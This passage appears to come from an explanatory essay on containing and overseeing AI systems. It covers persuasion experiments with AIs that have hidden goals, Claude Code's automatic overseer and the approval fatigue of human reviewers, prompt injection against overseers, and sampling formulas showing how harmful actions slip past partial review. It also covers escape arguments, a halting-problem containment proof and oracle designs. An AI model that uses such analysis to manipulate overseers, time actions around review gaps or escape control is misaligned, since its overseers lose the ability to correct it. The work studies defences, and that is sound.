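The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of gatekeepers, the riskiest is one who already partly wants to release the AI, perhaps because the project is late. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and a gatekeeper would presumably need more persuading.

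In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI's help. In one, a coding agent was setting up a website and sometimes had the hidden goal of getting access to the user's entire home folder. Across the four decisions, AIs with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time. Some people would probably have made the same choice anyway, so persuasion doesn't account for the whole figure. When a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the person about manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4 per cent. The warnings also made people follow honest AIs less often, by 8.6 percentage points.

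These experiments make it hard to believe that a text screen is safe just because its reader is intelligent. They provide less evidence about a trained gatekeeper who knows that the AI wants to get out, because none of them tested one.

### Judging actions instead of arguments

An overseer may not need to read the AI's explanations. In version B of the repair job, the overseer can block a command that would delete the invoices, whatever reason the AI gives. If it doesn't read those reasons, the AI has no obvious way to persuade it.

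Anthropic designed the automatic overseer for Claude Code, its coding agent, on this principle. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the overseer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has opened. The aim is to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the overseer got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks this is partly because a shorter record is easier to read, so the test doesn't prove that the explanations misled the overseer.

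Hiding the explanations also removes useful information. If the agent asks to cancel job 123, the overseer can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it. Human overseers have the same difficulty when they see only the command, and most would want to know why the AI thinks the command is necessary.

An AI can also influence people through its actions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could give simulated characters particular beliefs without talking to them, by moving objects and directing the characters between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. All the models found it easier to produce true beliefs than false ones. The characters were much simpler than an engineer, so this is only weak evidence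 that an AI could mislead a person in this way. But an engineer's beliefs about a repair come largely from what the AI has done, such as the tests it chose to run.

A gatekeeper can also defend against persuasion by deciding in advance to refuse every request for release, and then ignoring the arguments. An overseer can't use this defence, because refusing every command would make the AI as useless as switching it off. The overseer has to approve most commands and notice the few it should refuse.

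### Hundreds of approvals

Software developers already do this job. By default, coding agents have often asked the user for permission before running a command, which can mean hundreds of requests in one session. Anthropic has published how often Claude Code's users agree, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

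*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a smaller randomised study. In one group, 34 people approved or refused an agent's actions as they came up, and seven of the actions each person saw went beyond the task.

| What people reviewed | Share they approved |
|---|---|
| All permission requests in Claude Code, earlier figure | 93% |
| All permission requests in Claude Code, August 2026 | 97% |
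| Whole plans in Claude Code | 61% |
| Actions that went beyond the task | 40.3% |
| One clearly dangerous command | 86.4% |

The first two figures don't show that anyone was careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of all requests. The last two figures are more informative because the researchers knew that the right answer was to refuse. They differ by a factor of two, probably in part because one group had seven chances to notice a problem, while the other had to spot a single bad command among many routine ones. Rare problems are easy to miss, and an overseer of a well-behaved AI would be looking for very rare ones.

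Testers blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent near the start to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The repair job takes around 36 commands, so an engineer doing two repairs in a row would pass that point during the second. Fatigue could explain the decline, and so could automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it because it is usually right. Fifty harmless requests in a row would encourage both, and the experiment can't separate them.

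There are reasons to be cautious about the 86.4 per cent figure. Anthropic published it while making its own automatic overseer the default, and the testers were not protecting their own files. A developer on a live server with real invoices would presumably be more careful, though it is hard to guess how much more.

Many people eventually stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the request gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do to the files. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are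 thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and the share rose with experience. Experienced users may have good reason to trust the agent. But the second requirement for a reference monitor is that it is always invoked, and an overseer that its owner has switched off doesn't meet it, even if the AI did nothing to persuade the owner.

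Giving overseers fewer, larger decisions might help. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see and only 3 per cent of individual requests, so people evidently do push back when they have something substantial to judge. But in a plan the AI says what it intends to do and often why, so the reviewer is again judging arguments, with the risks that the persuasion experiments measured.

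Deciding in advance did not work well either. In the initial sample of the study on permission policies, people who wrote their own rules for the agent blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided as each action came up. They also approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. This figure is only roughly comparable with the other group's, because the two groups reviewed different mixes of actions.

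### Overseers that don't get tired

Anthropic's automatic overseer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for changes to important live systems. This is reasonable if they review a few actions carefully, but much less so if they review dozens a day.

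An automatic overseer has a different weakness, which is that others can manipulate it through the text it has to read. That text may come from the AI, or from a stranger who has put instructions for AI systems into a web page or file, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't show its overseer what the agent has read, mainly to guard against prompt injection.

The overseer can also misread the user. It missed about nine of 52 real actions that had gone too far, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it sometimes treated a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

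An overseer can read an AI's prose and still be useful. In experiments by Wachowiak and colleagues, one AI tried to persuade a user while a second AI read everything it wrote to the user and gave warnings. Across 16,212 simulated conversations, such warnings cut the first AI's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent, and even a much weaker model gave useful protection. But the experiments did not test an AI that writes to influence the overseer, as it would if it were trying to get an action past an automatic one.

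## Do boxes and overseers still work on an AI more capable than its keepers?

In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, even a much weaker model gave useful warnings about a stronger one, so an overseer doesn't have to match the AI it watches. But many writers on AI risk expect every restriction people place on an AI to fail once the AI is far enough ahead of them, an argument they first made about boxes.

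### The argument from superior capability

The only advantage of the prisoner in Vinge's story is that it thinks a million times faster than the people outside. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would still give it more than 57,000 years of thinking time. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than speed, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a thousand years of a dog's thoughts might never add up to a human insight. The prison story leaves out a similar limit. Speed helps a prisoner escape only if it can understand the way out, and a very fast dog might never work out how to open the front door.

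Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, presumes that the keepers will have some way to give the AI more access to the world, because many of its benefits depend on access. An AI that can talk to them could argue for more access by describing the diseases it would cure. Chalmers distinguishes AI+, which is more intelligent than people, from AI++, which is far more intelligent. He expects an AI++ to work out from human psychology exactly what to tell its keepers. Forbidding conversation wouldn't be enough if the AI had read human texts, because it could still behave in ways that would lead its observers to release it. A leakproof box would therefore have to keep out information about people, including any clues in the design of the AI's simulated world. Chalmers concludes that confining a superintelligence in this way is "almost certainly impossible".

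In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a talk for a general audience, Bostrom points out that human hackers find software bugs all the time and regularly get across air gaps by deceiving employees. He therefore sees little reason to be confident that a box would hold a superintelligence, and expects that "sooner or later, it will out." He also doubts that people could simply switch the AI off. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and had good reasons to switch off humanity, but people anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at this. Society may also have come to depend on the system by then, as it has on the internet, which Bostrom suggests has no obvious off switch.

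Some readers of Bostrom's book were not convinced. *Superintelligence 13* cites the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought the book neglected basic remedies such as shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. It also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who saw the matter as an engineering problem and remarked that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That is no longer true after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Kelly also predicted that people would keep correcting the mistakes, and both companies did make corrections, but only after the harm. Clegg's remedy could also come too late, because somebody has to notice the problem while shutting down the power can still help.

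None of these arguments is a proof. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" meaning proved impossible from stated assumptions and "impossible" meaning "I can't see any way to do that." Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom use the word, or imply it, in the second sense. Some limits also hold for any AI, however intelligent. For example, ten yes/no answers released at fixed times carry at most ten bits. But a more capable AI may do more harm with the same ten bits, and it may find channels that the designers failed to count.

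### Plans that people could neither foresee nor recognise

Carlsmith makes a more general version of the argument that also covers overseers. In his prison analogy, the designers of the bars can deliberately block only plans they could have foreseen, and the guards can block only plans they recognise in progress. He sees the central difficulty as that an advanced AI might have plans people could neither think of nor recognise. The repair job gives examples of the easier cases, in which people could foresee the plan or recognise it in progress.

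| Could people think of the plan beforehand? | Could they recognise it in progress? | What can stop it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A wall or an overseer | Deleting the invoices |
| Yes | No | A wall | Passing on data through the timing of answers |
| No | Yes | An overseer | An unexpected series of commands that begins to copy invoices to a strange place |
| No | No | Neither, except by luck | Nobody can give one |

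The argument is hard to assess because the last row has to stay empty: any plan a person could describe would belong in another row. Carlsmith finds it "extremely plausible" that a superintelligence would have some plans that people couldn't think of, but nobody can count them or say how capable an AI must be to find the first one. The overseer would be somewhat like a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, who sees every move and still loses. Even a right to veto moves would help only so much, because the beginner doesn't know which ones matter.

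The table also overstates how well walls work, because a defender who could think of a plan hasn't necessarily blocked it. Carlsmith gives the example of a skilled robber whose job is to protect a painting in a museum. The robber could think of any one way to steal it, but there are far too many to list and block, and most look innocent until it is too late.

Carlsmith argues that to stop plans beyond human understanding, the keepers would need better-than-human help, either to recognise the plans or to block them in advance. That help would probably come from other AIs. He thinks oversight could do a lot even against a superintelligence if the keepers can trust these helpers, perhaps because people and weaker trusted systems built them up step by step. Helpers they can't trust may also have plans that nobody can recognise, which leaves the keepers with the same problem, and he calls relying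 on such helpers "an extremely dicey game".

Testing the restrictions on a weaker AI gives only limited reassurance. Carlsmith compares it with reasoning that Fred can't escape from a prison because Bob, who is about as clever, tried very hard and failed. Fred may think of something Bob missed. The inference is even weaker if Fred is much cleverer than Bob, and a company would be relying on that weaker inference if it tested its box on this year's model and then used it for next year's.

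### Reviewing only some of the actions

Overseers have two further difficulties that boxes don't, even when humans can understand the AI's plans. Carlsmith calls the first oversight scarcity. An overseer might recognise every bad action it examined but cost too much to run on every action the AI takes, just as human labour made Saunders and colleagues' Blocker so expensive to train.

An obvious saving is to review a random share of the actions, f. Suppose that a certain harm requires k separate actions and that the overseer would stop the AI after seeing any one of them. All k actions escape review with probability

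(1 − f)ᵏ

If the company reviews one action in ten and the harm takes three actions, the chance that none of them is reviewed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Reviewing half of the actions lowers that chance to 12.5 per cent. In Carlsmith's own example, the company reviews one action in a thousand and the AI needs five actions to escape, so it would escape without being caught 99.5 per cent of the time.

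| Share reviewed | Harm takes 1 action | Harm takes 3 actions | Harm takes 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 9 in 10 | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

The formula assumes that the company decides separately for each action whether to review it. Many sensible arrangements break this assumption. If the company picks one repair job in ten and reads every command in it, three harmful commands in the same job all go unreviewed 90 per cent of the time, not the 73 per cent the formula gives. The formula also assumes that the AI cannot tell which actions the overseer will see.

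A second assumption is that the overseer recognises every bad action it reviews. If it recognises only a share d of them, again independently, the formula becomes (1 − fd)ᵏ. An overseer that reviews half of the actions and recognises 40 per cent of the bad ones it reviews has a 51 per cent chance of letting three bad actions through. If d is zero, as it is for the plans in the last row of Carlsmith's table, the bad actions always get through, even when the company reviews everything.

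Sampling works best on harms that take many small steps. If an AI copied 10,000 invoices one at a time and the company reviewed one action in a thousand, the chance that nobody saw the copying would be about 1 in 22,000. But on average, the AI would copy about a thousand invoices before the overseer caught it. For a harm that takes a single action, such as deleting the whole database, the company would have to review 99% of actions to have a 99% chance of catching it.

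A better arrangement would be to review every action of a dangerous type and sample the rest. This makes sense for deletions and payments, but it depends on somebody knowing the dangerous types in advance. The change to the rounding rule in the repair job was a one-line edit to a settings file, so it would probably have gone into the sampled group.

### Finding out too late

The second difficulty is delay, which Carlsmith calls oversight latency. An overseer may notice a bad action but respond too slowly to prevent the harm. In one of his examples, an automatic check quickly flags a problem, but nobody is available to review the warning until the next morning. During a twelve-hour wait, an AI that runs a command every ten seconds would run 4,320 more commands.

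Strictly, this can't happen to the overseer in version B, because no command takes effect until the overseer has judged it. The delay slows the AI down instead. If each of the 36 commands in a repair waits ten minutes for an engineer, the repair takes at least six hours. A company that finds this too slow may let the commands run and review them afterwards, and then the delay becomes a safety problem. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, raised its alert at least eleven days after the models had set up their second message exchange.

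A faster AI also has more time to think during any fixed delay, as Vinge's prisoner does. Its keepers can't always pause everything until they catch up. In Carlsmith's extreme example, an AI is fighting in a war, and freezing it might let the enemy invade.

Carlsmith considers scarcity and delay less fundamental problems than recognition, which seems right. Trusted AI overseers would be much cheaper and faster than people, so a company could largely solve the first two problems by paying for more computing power. But an overseer that checks every action in time may still be unable to tell which ones are bad, and more computing power helps with that only if it makes the overseer more capable.

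### A proof from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove that containment is impossible in Yudkowsky's first sense. The central argument already appears in a 2016 version with the same title. In the later paper, they suppose that somebody has built a perfect box in which experts can safely test a superintelligent AI. They then ask whether the experts could verify that the AI is harmless, and so know when to let it out.

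The AI is a program R that receives an input D, which represents the state of the world. R(D) is what happens when the program runs on that input. The containment problem has two parts:

- The harming problem is to decide, for every program R and input D, whether R(D) would harm people.
- The control problem is to stop R(D) from running if it would harm people and to let it run if it wouldn't.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some strategy prevents it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A sealed box fails the last condition because it also prevents harmless actions. Their definition is closer to describing a perfect overseer, one that blocks all harmful actions and no harmless ones.

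Their proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which will happen for every program and every input. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T ever stops, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
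3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Suppose that some checker could solve the harming problem. Asked about HaltHarm, it would also reveal whether T stops.
5. By Turing's theorem, no checker can do that for every T and I. So no checker can solve the harming problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input and could take at least one harmful action. It follows that no single procedure can solve the containment problem in every case.

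For example, suppose the AI in the repair job writes a patch that goes through the even numbers above 2 in order, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If the patch finds one, it deletes all the invoices. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To predict whether the patch will ever delete anything, a checker has to determine whether the conjecture is true. A checker that worked on every program would have to settle every mathematical question that somebody could build into a patch this way.

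### What the theorem leaves open

An engineer who found that patch would reject it in seconds, without needing to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a patch for a billing fault should never delete invoices. If the conjecture is true, the patch is harmless and the engineer has rejected it needlessly, but the company loses almost nothing.

The theorem allows cautious rules of this kind, which refuse some harmless programs, because it covers only checkers that correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case, keepers must accept a small but positive error rate when they decide whether a machine is harmful. All of those errors could be needless refusals, though the paper doesn't mention this. It also matters how much less useful a cautious rule would make the AI, which computability theory doesn't determine.

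An overseer can also avoid the prediction. The harming problem requires a judgment about a whole run before it begins, but the overseer in version B could let the search for the number go on and block the deletion if the program ever reached it. This works because the deletion is a single, recognisable action. A monitor can enforce a rule against such an action under Schneider's theorem, which concerns what a monitor can observe, not what a program can predict. But if an early, innocent-looking step makes a harm unavoidable, the overseer does have to predict the harm, and the difficulty that Alfonseca and colleagues describe returns.

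A third way around the theorem is to restrict the programs, since mathematicians and engineers can prove that certain programs behave correctly. *On Controllability of AI* gives the easy example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention that such proofs are used in train scheduling. They think this approach doesn't help with superintelligence, because a machine would need an unrestricted programming language and information about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

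That may be true of the AI itself, but the keepers could restrict what they accept from it. The company could require the AI to deliver its fix as a table of prices and rounding rules instead of a program. A simple checker could then confirm that every price was within agreed limits, however complicated the AI's reasoning had been. The theorem doesn't apply to this design, but the table could still contain a harmful choice that the limits allow, and many useful answers don't fit into a table.

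The proof also doesn't depend on the AI being more capable than people. It assumes only that the AI can run any program, which is true of ordinary computers. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that by a related result, Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable in general. So no procedure could verify every possible billing program, yet companies test their own billing software and most of the bills they send are correct.

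Particular cases can be settled even where no general method exists. The paper's example is the busy beaver, a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. When the paper came out, nobody had determined the champion among programs with five internal states, though the best known one stopped after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that stops runs for longer. Six-state programs are much harder to analyse. The record holder that Alfonseca and colleagues cite runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, and they reasonably expect a superintelligent machine to be harder still. The keepers would do better to choose designs they can analyse than to attempt every design.

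Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They call this "practical safety" and say it isn't obvious that anyone can assume the same of a superintelligence. Their worry is fair, but it comes from the argument about superior capability. A superintelligence might look for the cases that its checkers get wrong, which an ordinary app doesn't do.

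### What an imperfect restriction is good for

Most people who still want to contain AI accept that a superintelligence might get out, and they defend containment for more limited uses. Chalmers thinks a leakproof world is unattainable but still recommends simulated worlds for the first AIs at or somewhat above human level. He expects that keepers who avoid communicating with these systems can observe them, at least for an initial period, without giving them control over anything. He also sees a possible advantage in the limited power of the computers running the simulation, which would slow any rapid self-improvement.

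If the systems seemed benign under observation, Chalmers would remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later a connection to the physical world. If not, the keepers could leave them isolated. He warns that switching them off might not be acceptable, because it would be "a form of genocide" if they were conscious, but the keepers could slow the simulation down while they worked on something else. The plan relies on good behaviour under observation, which is weak evidence if the AI suspects it is being watched, so the gradual release is probably more valuable than the observation.

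Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs near human level. If people can recognise all of an AI's harmful plans in progress, the last row of his table is empty for that AI, and only scarcity, delay and the AI's attempts to mislead its overseers remain. He describes a "sweet spot" where AIs can help greatly with safety research but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Restrictions might keep AIs in this range long enough for their work to improve the next set of precautions. The range may be narrow, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven, and one that is ordinary at most tasks could be far better than its overseers at a critical one.

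Restrictions can also be one layer among several. Carlsmith recommends making an AI's motives as safe as possible and its options as restricted as possible, so that each safeguard covers for failures in the other. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that developers should always use physical barriers, though these aren't enough by themselves. *On Controllability of AI*, however, describes capability control as a temporary measure at best and argues that where the survival of humanity is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

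Whether partial safety is worth having depends partly on how the AI makes decisions. In Carlsmith's account, an AI turns against its keepers if its best plan for doing so looks better to it than its best plan for cooperating. Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at nothing and cooperation at 20. It would then try only if its chance of success were above 20 per cent. Precautions that cut that chance from 50 to 10 per cent would change its choice, although they would still fail one time in ten if it tried. But if it valued success at 1,000, the threshold would drop to 2 per cent and the same precautions wouldn't deter it. Yampolskiy's position fits an AI that values success enormously or misjudges its chances, while Carlsmith's fits one with more moderate aims. Nobody yet knows which kind of AI is more likely.

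### If the box holds

The dispute over whether a superintelligence would escape can obscure the problems that would remain if it didn't. A perfect box around one AI does nothing about the AIs that other people build, and it gives its keepers no way to know when opening it would be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice not to open it under any circumstances.

Competing developers would be under pressure to use fewer restrictions. Vinge thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so compelling that outlawing it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, told Chalmers that the American military would not try to prevent the creation of advanced AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 13*,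 a political scientist objected that other participants often wrote "we", as if every developer would behave in a similar, benign way. The commenter noted that even within one country, several security agencies keep secrets from one another and compete for money and prestige.

The number of developers matters for the same reason as the number of actions in the sampling formula. If ten developers each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a dangerous AI contained for a year, and their failures were independent, the chance that all ten succeeded would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Better boxes help only where developers use them. If all ten used boxes that were 99 per cent reliable each year, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 90 per cent over one year and 37 per cent over ten.

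In his talk, Bostrom proposes building an AI that would be safe even after it escaped, because it shares human values. He thinks this is achievable but harder than building a superintelligence without such values, and he worries that somebody will solve the easier problem first. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view *Superintelligence 13* also reports, puts less weight on values. He argues that people trust their neighbours mainly because shared institutions keep the peace, and that the same institutions could govern a population of AIs. Both proposals concern AIs that are already out in the world and no longer restricted by a box.

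A contained AI might still help its keepers reach a safer position, for example by designing better defences against other people's AIs. The keepers would then have to build its designs and use them outside the box. If the AI was far more capable than they were, they might not be able to tell a sound design from a harmful one, so containment could again fail through what Vinge called "helpful advice".

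## Which safeguards carry over between boxes and overseers?

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) also start from harmful advice in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They suppose that the box is perfect, so the AI can affect the world only through its answers, but those answers can still do harm. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the AI, and that release would earn it more reward than anything else. Their two designs change either the AI's reward or what it can say, so that it never gives such an answer.

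An oracle only answers questions, whereas the AI in version B of the repair job runs commands on a live server. A safeguard carries over fully if it works for the same reason in both settings, and partly if it covers only some actions or gives weaker protection. It doesn't carry over at all if it depends on the AI's output having no effect. Few researchers have tested safeguards in both settings, so most of these judgments come from reasoning about how each safeguard works.

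### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle that earns rewards for correct predictions has a reason to make its predictions come true. The counterfactual oracle removes that reason by earning a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. Someone asks for a number that a computer can check later, such as a company's profit in three months' time.
2. The oracle answers, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and it happens only occasionally.
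3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true number, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as a coin toss between a "read mode", in which the answer can change the world but the reward is always zero, and a "reward mode", in which the answer affects the reward but can't change the world. The oracle therefore gets no reward for influencing people.

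The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the true number, S is the accuracy score, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets the best average score by giving its honest expectation. A penalty equal to the squared error has this property.

Suppose the billing company asks the oracle how many customers will complain next month, and the oracle's score is 1,000 minus the square of its error. The oracle assigns equal probability to 40 and 60 complaints if nobody reads its answer.

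| Answer | Score if 40 complain | Score if 60 complain | Average score after an erasure | Reward if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1,500 | −700 | 0 |

An answer of 10 might lead the managers to relax their checks, but the oracle would earn nothing from that. With one erasure in every 100 questions, the three answers are worth 9, 8 and −7 on average, so the oracle answers 50. However, it gets feedback only after erasures, so at this rate it would need 50,000 questions to collect 500 scored predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people don't have to discard real answers.

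Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, a company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those people read, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the predictions.

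Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since people who ask a question intend to read the answer. The alternative is to ask for a prediction that stays true after people have read it, but several predictions may pass that test. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. An answer of 10 per cent would make itself true, and so would 90 per cent, so the oracle's choice between them would determine her chance of success.

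Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule that leaves it no discretion. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is a range from the outcome without any prediction to the figure people would reach by asking repeatedly until the answer stopped changing. For the company above, repeated asking gives 6, then 7.8, then about 8.9, and settles at 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

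Whether the objection matters depends on what the oracle is asked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want someone to act on the prediction and make it false. If the oracle predicts 50 complaints and the company then prevents them, the prediction was useful even though it described a world that never came about.

The design also requires that the automatic scoring be safe from manipulation and that the question have an outcome a computer can measure. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

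An overseer can't simply copy the design, because a command that nobody runs has no result to score, while a forecast of next month's complaints can be scored even if nobody reads it. The overseer could run a random selection of proposed commands in a disposable copy of the server and reward the AI only for those, not for commands run on the real server. The AI would then gain nothing from influencing the real company. This depends on how closely the copy resembles the server, and it becomes harder over a long job because the AI may notice which of the two it is working on. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expects this type of solution to help with incentive problems in many other contexts, which may include training an agent.

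Before approving a patch, an overseer might instead ask a counterfactual oracle how many wrong bills the patch would cause. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. By the same reasoning, the company would have to install some patches without seeing their forecasts, and it would be wise to do that on a copy too.

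### A short list of answers, scored at once

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people always read the answers. The oracle's safety comes from restricting it to a list of answers, none of which could lead to its release. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no".

Suppose the list contains five companies, and the question is which one's shares will perform best over the next week. The people asking can act on the answer, and at the end of the week they score it by

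R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one the oracle chose. First place earns 1, second 0.75, third 0.5, fourth 0.25 and last place nothing. The episode then ends. The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, because an oracle that cared about later rewards could give a series of answers that were harmless separately but dangerous together.

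This oracle can still make its own answer come true. Suppose that without a prediction, company A's shares would rise by 5 per cent and company B's by 3. If being named adds one percentage point, B reaches only 4, so the oracle has to name A to get the full score. If being named adds three points, B reaches 6 and overtakes A. The oracle then gets the full score for either answer, and its choice decides which company does best. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions like the first case, where naming a company can't change which one does best. They call these "top answer preserving". They also recommend questions whose answers don't depend on what people have read.

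An overseer can use a list in the same way. After engineers have checked each action, it might let the AI choose among restarting the billing service, restoring yesterday's backup and sending out the bills. Checking a series of actions is much harder. Restoring a backup and sending out bills may each be safe, but sending bills from an old backup could charge people for invoices they have already paid. With ten permitted commands, a 36-step repair could follow any of 10³⁶ sequences.

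Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same difficulty with two oracles. Designers might trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask each oracle for half of the answer, but this is safe only if they can verify and reward the first half before running the second oracle. Designers often can't verify an agent's early steps this way, because nobody knows whether those steps were right until the job is finished.

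Some choices are also hard to score even after they have been carried out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that when an oracle recommends a research project, its users could fund both that project and a randomly selected one, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. The billing company could similarly install the AI's preferred fix for half of its customers and a random fix from the list for the rest, but it would knowingly give some customers a fix that was probably worse.

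### A sealed room with the operator inside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a physical box to limit an AI's incentives to what happens inside the box. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a learning program that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The program prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The program chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.

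BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for that episode are fixed. Gaining power outside would therefore not increase those rewards, even if BoMAI knew exactly how to do it. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass cell inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining.

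The argument has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work and might get this wrong. For example, it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds, which later events outside the room could change. Cohen and colleagues therefore make it initially favour explanations that use little memory to model what happens during an episode. An explanation's initial weight is proportional to βˡ, where l is the amount of memory it uses for this and β is a number between 0 and 1. Ten extra units of memory reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion if β is 0.1. An explanation that models the outside world as well as the room should need more memory, and so start with a lower weight.

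The safety theorem shows that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI plans only with "benign" explanations from some point on approaches one. An explanation is benign if the rewards in an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

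The results depend on several assumptions:

- BoMAI must start with the true explanation of its world, and the mentor's true way of acting, among the possibilities it considers. It would have to simulate the entire world, and Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable".
- Any sufficiently accurate explanation that isn't benign must use more memory than the true one. Their evidence is that successful programs used more memory in larger simulated environments. They looked at only ten environments and describe the evidence as preliminary.
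- The room must leak no information while the door is shut, and nobody may tamper with the computer.

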